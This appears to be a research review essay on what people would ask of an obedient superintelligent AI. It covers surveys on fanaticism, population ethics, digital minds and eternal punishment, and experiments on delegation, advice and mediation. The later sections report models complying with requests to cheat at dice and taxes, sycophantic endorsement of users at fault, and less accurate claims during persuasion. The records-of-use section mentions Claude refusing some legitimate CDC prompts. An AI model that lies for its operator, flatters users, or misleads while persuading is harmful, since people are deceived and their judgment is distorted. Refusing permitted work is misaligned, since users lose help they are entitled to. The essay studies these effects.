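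They define fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. They judged the causes of each atrocity themselves, and say they are not historians and are unsure about many cases. The two exceptions were the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, where it was rivalry between great powers.

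The count depends on debatable choices. Althaus and colleagues split the Second World War into three entries. Adjusting death tolls for world population, which they did not do, would probably have added the Napoleonic Wars to the list and reduced the count to seven. But the broader finding doesn't depend on the top ten. Among episodes that killed more than 500,000 people, fanatics were responsible for 69% of deaths and people who clearly weren't fanatics for 16%.

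It matters more that the list includes only intentional killing. It leaves out the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million people, and famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million. The Atlantic and Islamic slave trades each killed more than 15 million, but mostly before 1800. Althaus and colleagues chose intentional deaths because they show what people want for its own sake, which should matter more as technology removes accidents and disease. That makes sense for AI that carries out its operator's wishes. But people can also do great harm through indifference, as factory farming shows, and a list of intentional killings can't measure that harm.

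Commenters on LessWrong disputed how much to blame ideology. One pointed out that the Mongols killed huge numbers of people just to build an empire, and tolerated many religions. The commenter compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would have trampled just as many people without him. Germany, for example, had grievances after 1918 that might have led to war anyway. On this view, the real danger is one group becoming much stronger than others, and the remedy is to spread power.

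Althaus and colleagues replied that very unequal power can prevent war. Between about 1990 and 2015, the United States was far stronger than any rival, and wars between states were rare. They think the values of whoever holds power matter more than how unequal the power is. A conqueror who only wants land may be willing to trade and, unlike some fanatics, has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever. The commenter answered that even a benevolent power can change its values later, and then nobody will be able to stop it. Another commenter noted that unequal power has sometimes spread good ideas, as in Britain's campaign against the slave trade, though often by terrible means.

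Both explanations could be right. Fanatics with little power can't kill millions, and most powerful states don't try to. Fanatical regimes control only a small share of the world economy today. That is reassuring while power stays divided, but it would be less reassuring if one of them got far ahead in AI.

Democracies were responsible for less than 3% of deaths in the larger episodes, while totalitarian states were responsible for 60%. The figure for democracies is a little low because it counts only deaths they caused directly and leaves out their support for killers elsewhere. In 1965 and 1966, for example, the Indonesian army and its allies killed at least half a million people in a purge of suspected communists, with American encouragement. Even so, the gap between democracies and totalitarian states is far too large for this omission to explain.

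Deaths are also a poor measure of life under a bad government. North Korea's government has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, too few for the list, but most of the country's 26 million people live in poverty and fear. South Koreans, who shared a language and history with North Koreans until 1945, are more than 20 times richer and far freer. The comparison shows how much can depend on who takes control at the start.

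### Rulers who don't need their people's work

Every government in these cases still needed its people's work. States that get most of their revenue from oil or diamonds need it less, so they are the closest historical parallel to the AI-funded governments that worry Kulveit and colleagues.

Some of these states have neglected their citizens. Teodoro Obiang seized power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, and oil later gave the country one of the highest average incomes in Africa. Most people stayed poor while his family bought mansions abroad. Norway, by contrast, saved its oil money in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per resident. Botswana spent much of its diamond money on schools, roads and health care. Both countries held elections before the money arrived, which suggests that it matters a great deal whether people can remove their rulers when the wealth appears.

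Qatar's citizens have little political power, and the state hardly needs their labour, yet it gives them free health care and well-paid government jobs. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population and do most of the work. Until recent reforms, many of them couldn't change jobs or leave the country without their employer's permission. So the people whose work the rulers needed most were treated worst. The rulers may treat citizens well because they see them as their own people, or because they fear what they would do if angry. Either motive would be good news for the citizens of a state funded by AI, but not for outsiders such as foreigners and digital minds.

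Larger comparisons haven't settled the matter. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo compared countries with their own past and found no general sign that resource wealth made them less democratic. Countries that come to depend on oil may already have differed from others in ways that made democracy less likely.

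But even an oil state needs some people to run its oil fields and its army, unless AI can do that work. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the shah, and production collapsed. The following February, the army declared itself neutral and the government fell.

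## Surveys: what people say they want from the far future

An army of intent-aligned machines would keep doing what its operator wanted, whereas the shah's soldiers could stop fighting for him, so it matters what people would ask for. Researchers have surveyed the public on topics ranging from household chores to eternal torture. Most of the answers are modest, but a minority of people say they want things that would be catastrophic if a powerful AI carried them out.

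### Wishes for the next few years

In December 2025, Anthropic invited its users to tell an AI interviewer what they hoped for and feared from AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. One question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude sorted each person's main wish into a category. The largest group, 18.8%, wanted to do better work. Others wanted personal growth or better wellbeing (13.7%), or help with running their lives (13.5%). Only 9.4% mainly wanted AI to solve a problem for society, such as disease, poverty or climate change.

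These answers don't show that people would spend most of a superintelligence's effort on themselves, because the question asked what AI would do "for you" and Claude recorded only one wish per person. Anthropic (2026) found a different pattern when the polling company YouGov asked 51,993 Americans in late 2025 to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer came first, with 48%, and helping people with disabilities came second, with 36%. Making life easier in general got 23%. Both results are weak evidence about what people want from the far future, since respondents were probably thinking of the next few years.

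In the interviews, many people first asked for help with their work. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. This matters for intent alignment because an AI that acted on the first answer might just help them take on more work.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* surveys 1,041 people in 64 countries about a world in which AI handles most tasks. Given the choice, 52% chose guaranteed jobs with shorter hours and 39% chose a guaranteed income. People who chose jobs talked mainly about purpose, identity and the company of others, although only 27% of all respondents thought they had a good job themselves.

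Small changes in the question changed the answers a lot. When the researchers asked what people would want for their own community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. When they asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67% chose cash sent directly to people, and 9% chose government grants or better public services. The researchers suspect that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. This fits with another result, that 56% distrusted their own government. An AI trying to do what the public wants would have to decide which answer to act on.

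Survey respondents can also endorse generosity without giving anything up. In the same project, 64% said such a fund should go first to the poorest regions, even if AI hadn't caused their poverty, yet rich countries' aid budgets are small and shrinking. The sample isn't representative either, since two thirds of respondents were under 35 and all came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

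Some people would rather not have the technology at all. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of Americans, only 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits. Yet 65.9% agreed that AI would let humanity push beyond its current limits.

### How many people, and how much suffering

Settling other galaxies would mean deciding how many people should exist and how much suffering is acceptable. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 5,776 Americans simplified versions of these questions in nine online experiments.

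In the first experiment, people imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some always felt as if they were falling in love, and the rest felt as if someone were torturing them. On average, participants said that about 76% would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Torture may simply be more intense than love, so in another experiment the researchers made the happiness and suffering mild and told participants they were exactly equal in intensity. The average fell to about 62%. The most common answer was 51%, which gives suffering no extra weight.

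People may be more cautious when they have to create the world themselves. In a pilot study, the team asked 172 participants how many happy people a new world would need, alongside ten who suffer, before they would push a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000, or a hundred happy people for each one who suffers. Pushing a button is closer to instructing an AI than rating a world is, so the higher figure may be more relevant.

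The public seems to think that creating extra happy people is good. Many philosophers think that it is neither good nor bad, although making existing people happy is good. If they are right, leaving the galaxies empty loses nothing. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), survey participants gave an average of 5.1 to adding one very happy person to a world of a million people who felt neither good nor bad. They gave an average of 3.1 to adding a very unhappy person, so the two changes were about equally far from the neutral score of 4.

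But people don't want happy populations to grow without limit. The researchers described a happy civilisation with several Earth-like planets and no risk of overcrowding or running out of resources. Participants preferred a population of 10,000 to one of 1,000, but they preferred one billion to ten billion. Their median ideal population was 1.5 million, which would leave more than 13,000 of the reachable galaxies for each person. They may have worried about crowding anyway, and the instructions didn't rule out other civilisations elsewhere.

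Another experiment tested whether thinking harder changed participants' answers. Participants compared a population of 1,000 people at the highest possible happiness, 100, with a larger population that was less happy. The researchers told half of the participants to follow their gut reaction and the other half to think long and hard. In the table, scores above 4 favour the larger population and those below 4 the smaller one.

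| Larger population | Gut reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| A billion people at 50 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Reflection moved people towards the total view. They still slightly preferred a thousand ecstatic people to a billion who were half as happy, even though the billion had 500,000 times as much happiness in total. If the total view is correct, a few minutes of reflection moved people only a small part of the way towards it. The instruction may also have encouraged them to do the multiplication without changing what they cared about.

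These questions are difficult, and participants answered them online for less than a dollar. The researchers excluded 159 of the 622 people in this experiment for misunderstanding what zero meant on the happiness scale. In a related experiment, fewer than half of participants noticed that two populations had the same total happiness.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* bases its conclusion on the finding that, as populations got larger, people's wish for fewer unhappy people became stronger, while their wish for more happy people faded and then reversed. An operator with these preferences would care more about preventing huge amounts of misery than about creating huge amounts of happiness. Caviola was more careful in a discussion of *The psychology of population ethics*, calling the project a first exploration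 and warning against simply accepting lay people's intuitive reactions.

### Digital minds

Most future beings could be digital, so the public's attitude to them might matter more than its views on the size of the human population. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has surveyed Americans about this since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) gives the institute's newest published results, from late 2024. In a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, 45% believed it didn't, and 38% weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023.

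An AI that enforced such a ban would prevent digital minds from suffering, but it would also prevent happy ones from existing. On the total view, that could lose most of the value of the future. Some supporters may want to protect digital minds from people, while others may want to protect people from digital minds. The first group would presumably want any digital minds created despite the ban to be treated well, while the second might not care. AI has changed a lot since 2024. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran another wave of the survey in 2025.

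Experts expect the public to be divided over protecting digital minds. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 specialists in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Their median forecast was that half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds, and 30% would support civil rights beyond that. If digital minds couldn't vote, an evenly divided public might not do much for them.

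Pauketat and colleagues also gave their survey to 1,510 Americans on Prolific, using its "representative sample" option. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. On Prolific, 57% supported the ban, nine points lower than in the other group, and respondents showed less moral concern for AI. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI didn't explain most of the gap, so researchers can't easily correct for it. This is a reason for caution about every survey that relies on Prolific, including much of the research on punishment.

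### Punishment without end

The most disturbing answers come from a survey that Althaus, Harris and colleagues describe in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. It covered 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. One statement in the survey was that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".

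The researchers counted people only if they agreed with the statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserves such pain forever. In the US, the UK and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

Results were similar for two other statements, that the world should have a system for making deserving people feel unbearable pain forever and that the respondent would create one if they could. Across the statements, the figure was about 16–19% in China and 10–14% in the US. Since most people in China aren't religious, belief in hell can't be the whole explanation.

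These percentages come from the 1,084 people who remained after the researchers removed about two thirds of the sample. To be included, people had to pass two attention checks, say they had answered honestly and give a believable age. The researchers also excluded anyone whose answers totaled more than 110%, such as someone who said that 80% of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 60% deserved endless pain.

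The dispute over careless answers began with a supplementary table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain. A reader thought this so crazy that either the team must have mixed up the results or many people must have answered at random. The researchers replied that the table covered 2,980 people, nearly everyone who took part, including many who weren't paying attention. In the filtered sample, a quarter of Chinese respondents put the share at 10% or more. The reader pointed out that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, those who passed the checks might still be less careful than the Americans and Britons.

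Harris, who analysed the data, replied that people clicking at random were very unlikely to give all three matching answers. Three of the seven possible responses to the hell statement count as agreement, and "forever" was one of 11 possible durations, so someone clicking at random would give both answers about 4% of the time, well below 11%. The share of people with matching answers also stayed about the same when the team dropped all the attention checks. The researchers hadn't recorded how long people took over each question, so they couldn't use speed to detect carelessness.

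But a careless person who always picks the last option, rather than clicking at random, would agree with the statement and choose "forever". The check on the percentages would catch such people only if they also moved both sliders far to the right. The Pakistani data look particularly weak, since only 13% of that sample passed the filters. Of those, 51% agreed that we should create hell, 25% also chose "forever", and 10.5% gave all three matching answers. Either many people hadn't thought about what they were agreeing to, or they meant something milder, such as wanting hell as a deterrent.

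Even attentive people may not have meant what they said. Althaus and colleagues suspect that many read the question as asking whether they were for or against evil people. Many believers would also say that punishment after death is up to God. Presumably, few of those who agreed would be willing to torture anyone themselves, let alone for a million years.

The gap between what people say they want and what they do is less reassuring if machines do the work. Stated wishes are a poor guide to behaviour because acting on a wish usually takes time, money and a willingness to do unpleasant things. Althaus and colleagues point out that with an obedient superintelligence, carrying out a wish could be as quick and abstract as answering a survey question. An operator might tell the AI what these respondents told the researchers, and never see the result. Whether the AI would first ask if the operator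 really meant it depends on how well it understands what the operator wants.

### Questions that nobody seems to have asked

No survey appears to have asked a representative sample how people should divide or use the resources of other galaxies. The closest is *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), which asked 14,866 people whether they wanted life to spread into the cosmos, who should control superintelligence and what a future civilisation should strive for. Respondents chose to take a survey that accompanied a book about AI, so they were probably much more interested in the subject than most people. Wanting life to spread also doesn't settle who should own the galaxies, or whether to fill them with people, digital minds or nature reserves.

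No one seems to have asked people whether they would follow their own reflective selves, either. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most would find the idea confusing or unwelcome. A survey could test this by asking what the buyer of the birthday present should do, and then asking the same question with a galaxy at stake.

There is some indirect evidence in the punishment survey, where 19% of people scored below the midpoint on a measure of open-mindedness. On average, they leaned towards disagreeing with statements such as "people should always consider evidence against their beliefs". So most people at least say they are open to changing their minds. One reader suggested having an AI talk to the people who wanted eternal punishment, to see how firmly they held that view. That would be a small trial of the two-step story, since it would show whether people still hold some of the worst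 wishes after talking with a patient adviser.

### From the public to the operators

A small minority with terrible wishes could matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the world divides power. Suppose 12% of people would order an AI to create hell, and a council of 12 people chosen at random controls the future. If the council acts by majority vote, the chance that at least seven members want hell is about one in 6,000. If each member instead gets a twelfth of the galaxies and nobody can interfere with anyone else's share, the chance that at least one creates a hell is 78%, though each could do so only in their own share.

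The people who end up with the most powerful AI won't be a random sample, though. They may be better educated and more used to weighing consequences than the average respondent, or they may be more ruthless. In the punishment survey, people who scored higher on a measure of sadism were somewhat more likely to want hell (a correlation of 0.25). So were people who thought society should always follow their own core beliefs, whether or not others agreed (0.37). If such people are more likely to gain power, as they have been in many dictatorships, the share of the general public who want hell will underestimate the share among those who control the AI.

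Americans already doubt that AI companies and the federal government would act on the public's wishes. In Anthropic's survey, 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, 20% trusted the federal government, and 43% trusted independent experts. Researchers could ask company executives and heads of government the questions about hell, digital minds and galaxies, but these respondents would have strong reasons to give whatever answer sounded best.

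## Experiments: how people behave when a machine does what they ask

Experiments avoid part of the problem with surveys, because researchers can pay people and watch what they do. Nobody can run an experiment with a superintelligence, but current AI is good enough to test whether people ask for worse things when a machine carries them out, whether its advice makes them wiser, and whether it can help groups agree.

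### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

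The first study had 597 American participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest instructed a simple program to report for them. One group wrote a rule for each number, such as reporting a 6 after rolling a 3. Another group trained the program by choosing a set of example reports that was accurate, sometimes inflated or all sixes. A third group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

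| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example reports | About 50% |
| By setting a dial | About 15% |

The second study had 801 participants. Some again had to report the rolls themselves, while the rest could choose whether to use the program. About half of those with a choice used it, and their honesty varied in almost the same way.

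People who wrote rules had to spell out each lie, while people who used the dial could ask for profit and leave the lying to the program. Köbis and colleagues think this matters because people avoid cheating partly to keep a good opinion of themselves, and a vague instruction makes it easier to cheat and still keep that opinion.

The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the difference, though. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so someone who set the dial at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time, close to the rate the researchers found. Moving it just one notch away from accuracy counted as partial cheating. But the main results were the same when the researchers measured how inflated the reports were, so the counting rule can't fully explain them.

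The dial is the most like using an intent-aligned AI of the three methods, because the operator names a goal and lets the machine decide how to reach it. Such an AI would have to work out whether an operator who asks for profit also wants it to lie. Some operators might prefer not to tell it, or even not to know whether it lies.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English, both for an AI model and for another person. By their own account, they asked for at least some cheating about a quarter of the time, with no clear sign that they asked for more of it from machines than from people. But the machines obeyed much more often. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Human agents often refused and reported the true rolls, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions.

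The fourth study replaced the dice with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, and 35% of the amount they declared went to the Red Cross. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. Across the dice and tax tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. Machines carried out about 95% of these instructions in the dice task and 60% in the tax task.

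The earlier example of a coup with 1,000 accomplices assumed that each had only a 1% chance of refusing. In these experiments, most people refused when only a few cents were at stake. But they risked losing only a small bonus, while a soldier who disobeys may go to prison or be shot.

Developers can make models less willing to cheat, but Köbis and colleagues found this difficult. In the die-roll experiment, a general reminder that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity" changed GPT-4's usual behavior, but the three other models still mostly cheated. The most effective method was to end the user's own instruction with a sentence forbidding the model to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. To protect people this way, someone would have to anticipate every kind of wrongdoing. Such a ban is also an exception to intent alignment, like the rule against helping with coups.

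Using a machine can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated in a game where a group has to pay enough into a shared pot to avoid a loss that could hit everyone. This game is closer to paying for a moral public good than to cheating at dice. Perhaps people cooperate more when they have to settle on a plan before they can see others holding back. The same paper cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person, so the kind of task seems to matter a great deal.

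### Advice that flatters

An operator might behave better with a good adviser. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the adviser is too agreeable. The researchers first gave 11 AI models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. One set of requests consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The researchers chose only posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

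They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either flattering or not.

| | Felt more in the right | Less willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| First imagined quarrel experiment | 62% | 28% |
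| Second imagined quarrel experiment | 43% | 21% |
| Real conflict | 25% | 10% |

These figures compare people who got flattering advice with people who got more critical advice. The experiments had no group that thought the quarrel over alone, so they can't show whether AI advice is worse than none. They do show that the choice of adviser matters, and participants tended to prefer the worse one. They trusted the flattering AI more, rated its answers more highly and were keener to use it again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference to its effect on their judgement.

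The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggests one reason for the effect. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view. This is worrying for the two-step story, in which people first ask AI what they ought to do. The beings most affected by an operator's choices, such as digital minds or people not yet born, may be unable to speak for themselves, so they would depend on the AI adviser to mention them.

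### Persuasion in either direction

AI can also move people away from the views they started with. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about a political issue. The researchers chose from 707 issues, balanced between left and right, and told the model which side to argue for. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's views by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, and a follow-up of an earlier experiment with GPT-4o found that 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained a month later.

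The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But the models were less accurate when they made more factual claims. When the March GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

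The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. So an honest adviser may be able to persuade people about as well as a dishonest one. But the researchers chose which side a model argued for, and the same method worked for opposing causes. A person's change of mind after such a conversation is therefore poor evidence that the new view is better.

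Human opponents may not be able to match AI's persuasiveness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters (including four world champions), and found that AI was more persuasive than the experts.

Two experiments found that AI can shift moral views in much the same way. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and a utilitarian one that argued from the total wellbeing an action would produce. In their first study, 124 people each discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two. Afterwards, the average person who had talked to the rule-based chatbot put more weight on rules than roughly 82% of those who had talked to the utilitarian one. Two weeks later the figure was about 70%. The utilitarian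 chatbot had a similar effect toward utilitarian views, and that effect faded less.

Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers without adopting a new outlook. But a second experiment also found effects on people's opinions of public policies, which are harder to explain by memory.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used a chatbot to try to make the same people stricter about some actions and more lenient about others. The 53 participants rated how immoral each action was on a nine-point scale and then discussed it with the chatbot. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and to 7.0 two weeks later. Participants found the chatbot that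 argued for a side no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests they didn't notice its influence.

A weakness of that study, besides its size, is that the ratings might have shifted even without the chatbot's influence. Extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle, and the chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was high and for strictness when it was low. The comparison conversations included both high and low ratings, so any drift there could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this explanation out. Lyu and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly assigning people to chatbots.

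These results make the theoretical worry about AI corrupting people's values more concrete. They also fit Carlsmith's argument that one person's reflection can lead to several different conclusions. If a few conversations can move someone towards judging actions by rules or by consequences, whoever picks the adviser has some influence over what that person concludes. However, neither experiment tested a model that was only trying to help someone think.

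### Helping people think without giving an opinion

A more neutral adviser can still affect people's values, at least briefly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to give advice about other people's real dilemmas. Some first talked a dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them reason without recommending anything or promoting any values. Others read a fixed, AI-written list of considerations.

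Compared with the readers, people who talked to any of the three models put more weight on personal interests and less on their relations with others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale and came mostly from values about getting ahead. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which people considered without AI. The shift might never fade in a ruler who consulted AI before every decision.

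Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, got more encouraging results. They put 1,173 Americans in groups of three to discuss a controversial policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing by themselves, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

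Groups had better discussions after using the chatbot, and about 62% of them scored higher than the typical video group on a measure that rewards giving reasons and respecting objections. Writing alone brought no detectable improvement and left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. The chatbot helped only in groups whose members disagreed to begin with. These results give some support to the idea that people reflect better with others than alone. They also suggest that such a chatbot might not help a ruler whose advisers all share the same outlook.

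The grades call for caution because the same AI model questioned the participants and graded the discussions. Rahman and colleagues found that people's advice kept words and ideas from their conversations with AI, so a model might give higher grades to discussions in which people had picked up its way of talking. Li and colleagues checked the grades against another Google model and had humans check 108 messages. Agreement was good in both checks, but neither completely rules out this bias.

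The chatbot also made people change their minds sooner, without making them change more overall. During the seven minutes, 30% of those who talked to it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of the writers and 17% of the video watchers. By the end of the group discussion, people in all three conditions had changed their ratings by about the same amount. So talking to the chatbot may have had some of the same effect as a group discussion, which would be useful to anyone who had nobody to argue with.

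### The Habermas Machine

People who disagree after reflecting may still find something they can all accept. The best-known attempt to help them do this with AI is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system holds a simulated election to choose the winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their comments to write a new one.

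To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers gave one member of each of 75 groups the job of writing statements, with some training and a generous bonus for success. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, a modest advantage over people who weren't professional mediators. The machine also took seconds rather than minutes, which would matter more with thousands of participants.

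The groups also became less divided. Agreement, measured as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to a 60–40 split becoming 64–36. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't change among 372 people who only read one another's opinions. When a human mediator's statement won, views converged about as much as with the machine, so good mediation may matter more than who provides it.

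The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. On average, minorities made up 29% of a divided group, and their views had a 29% weight in the first statements. After the round of criticism, that weight rose to 36%. The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

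Later experiments with other systems have had mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), each member of a three-person group knew different facts about some candidates, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what they knew. Groups whose AI facilitator joined the shared discussion were best at bringing out the important facts. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups dividing money between charities felt no more satisfied or heard with an AI facilitator than without one.

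Talking to AI alone doesn't seem to bring political opponents together either. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared conversations with AI to deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens study an issue and discuss it before giving their opinions. About 44% of the people who talked to AI said it had changed their views, but unlike the polls, the conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. A more specific design may do better. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used chatbots that spoke for one party and found that polarization fell when a chatbot from the user's own party disagreed with them or one from the other party agreed with them.

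People may not want AI to run their discussions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a discussion if AI was running it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes to Volpe the objection that a system built to maximise agreement may work against the free exchange of reasons that Habermas had in mind. People can endorse a statement because it is vague or because they are tired of arguing.

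*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by the Habermas Machine's developers, returns to the question of fairness. Someone has to choose the rule for combining people's predicted rankings. The rule can treat everyone equally or give extra weight to a minority, and an earlier version of the system tried one that considered only the person who disagreed most. Whoever controls the rule could change the outcome without changing anything people wrote.

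The bigger limitation for the long-run future is that nobody in the main experiments had to give anything up. Ana and Ben, the utilitarians who want to fill the galaxies with serenity and hilarity, might sign a statement that happiness matters and that both sides deserve respect, but they would still have to divide the galaxies. If one ruler already owned all the galaxies, that ruler would not need a mediator.

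### From 25 cents to a galaxy

People may behave with intent-aligned AI as they did in the cheating experiments, where many were willing to benefit from a lie as long as they didn't have to state it explicitly, and many refused to tell one for somebody else. How often Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed doesn't matter much, because an intent-aligned AI obeys its operator by definition, apart from its mistakes.

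Even that is a long way from a ruler with a superintelligence. The participants were ordinary people recruited online, they could gain at most 25 cents by cheating at the dice, and the only victims were researchers. Köbis and colleagues point out that the task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and dishonest selling. That is better than most laboratory games, but these are petty offences. Higher stakes could make people behave worse, because they have more to gain, or better, because serious harm is harder to dismiss as trivial.

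Persuasion is just as hard to extrapolate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as the leading models of early 2025 would move opinions by only about three more points. They also found that differences in later training could have a larger effect than this. Their estimate comes from models far less capable than a superintelligence, so it leaves two possibilities open. People may be hard to persuade beyond a certain point, however clever the arguments, or a much better persuader may find untested methods. These studies also followed people for a month at most, while a ruler might listen to the same adviser for decades.

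The results on flattery seem more likely to apply to rulers, because the effect depends on an ordinary liking for approval, and powerful people attracted flatterers long before AI. A ruler could also replace any adviser who was too critical, which participants in the experiments couldn't do.

Researchers could narrow some of these gaps without waiting for better AI. They could repeat the cheating experiments with officials and executives, and with harms to other people greater than a few cents. They could also test an AI that describes exactly what it is about to do and waits for approval. Most people stayed honest when they had to write out a rule for every number, so this might stop some operators who would rather not know exactly what the AI will do, but it wouldn't stop an operator who had read the description and wanted the harm.

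## Records of use: what people, companies and governments ask of AI today

People already send AI models billions of messages a day. Records of this use show what people ask for when no researcher chooses the task or pays them a bonus.

These records are still a poor guide to what people would ask of a fully obedient AI, because today's models are only partly intent-aligned. They also follow their makers' rules and sometimes refuse requests. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

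People who expect a refusal may never ask, so the worst wishes are probably missing from the records. Today's models also can't give anyone a galaxy or permanent power, so the records don't show whether people would ask for these if they could get them. Most of the figures come from AI companies, which use their own models to sort conversations into categories.

### What individuals ask for

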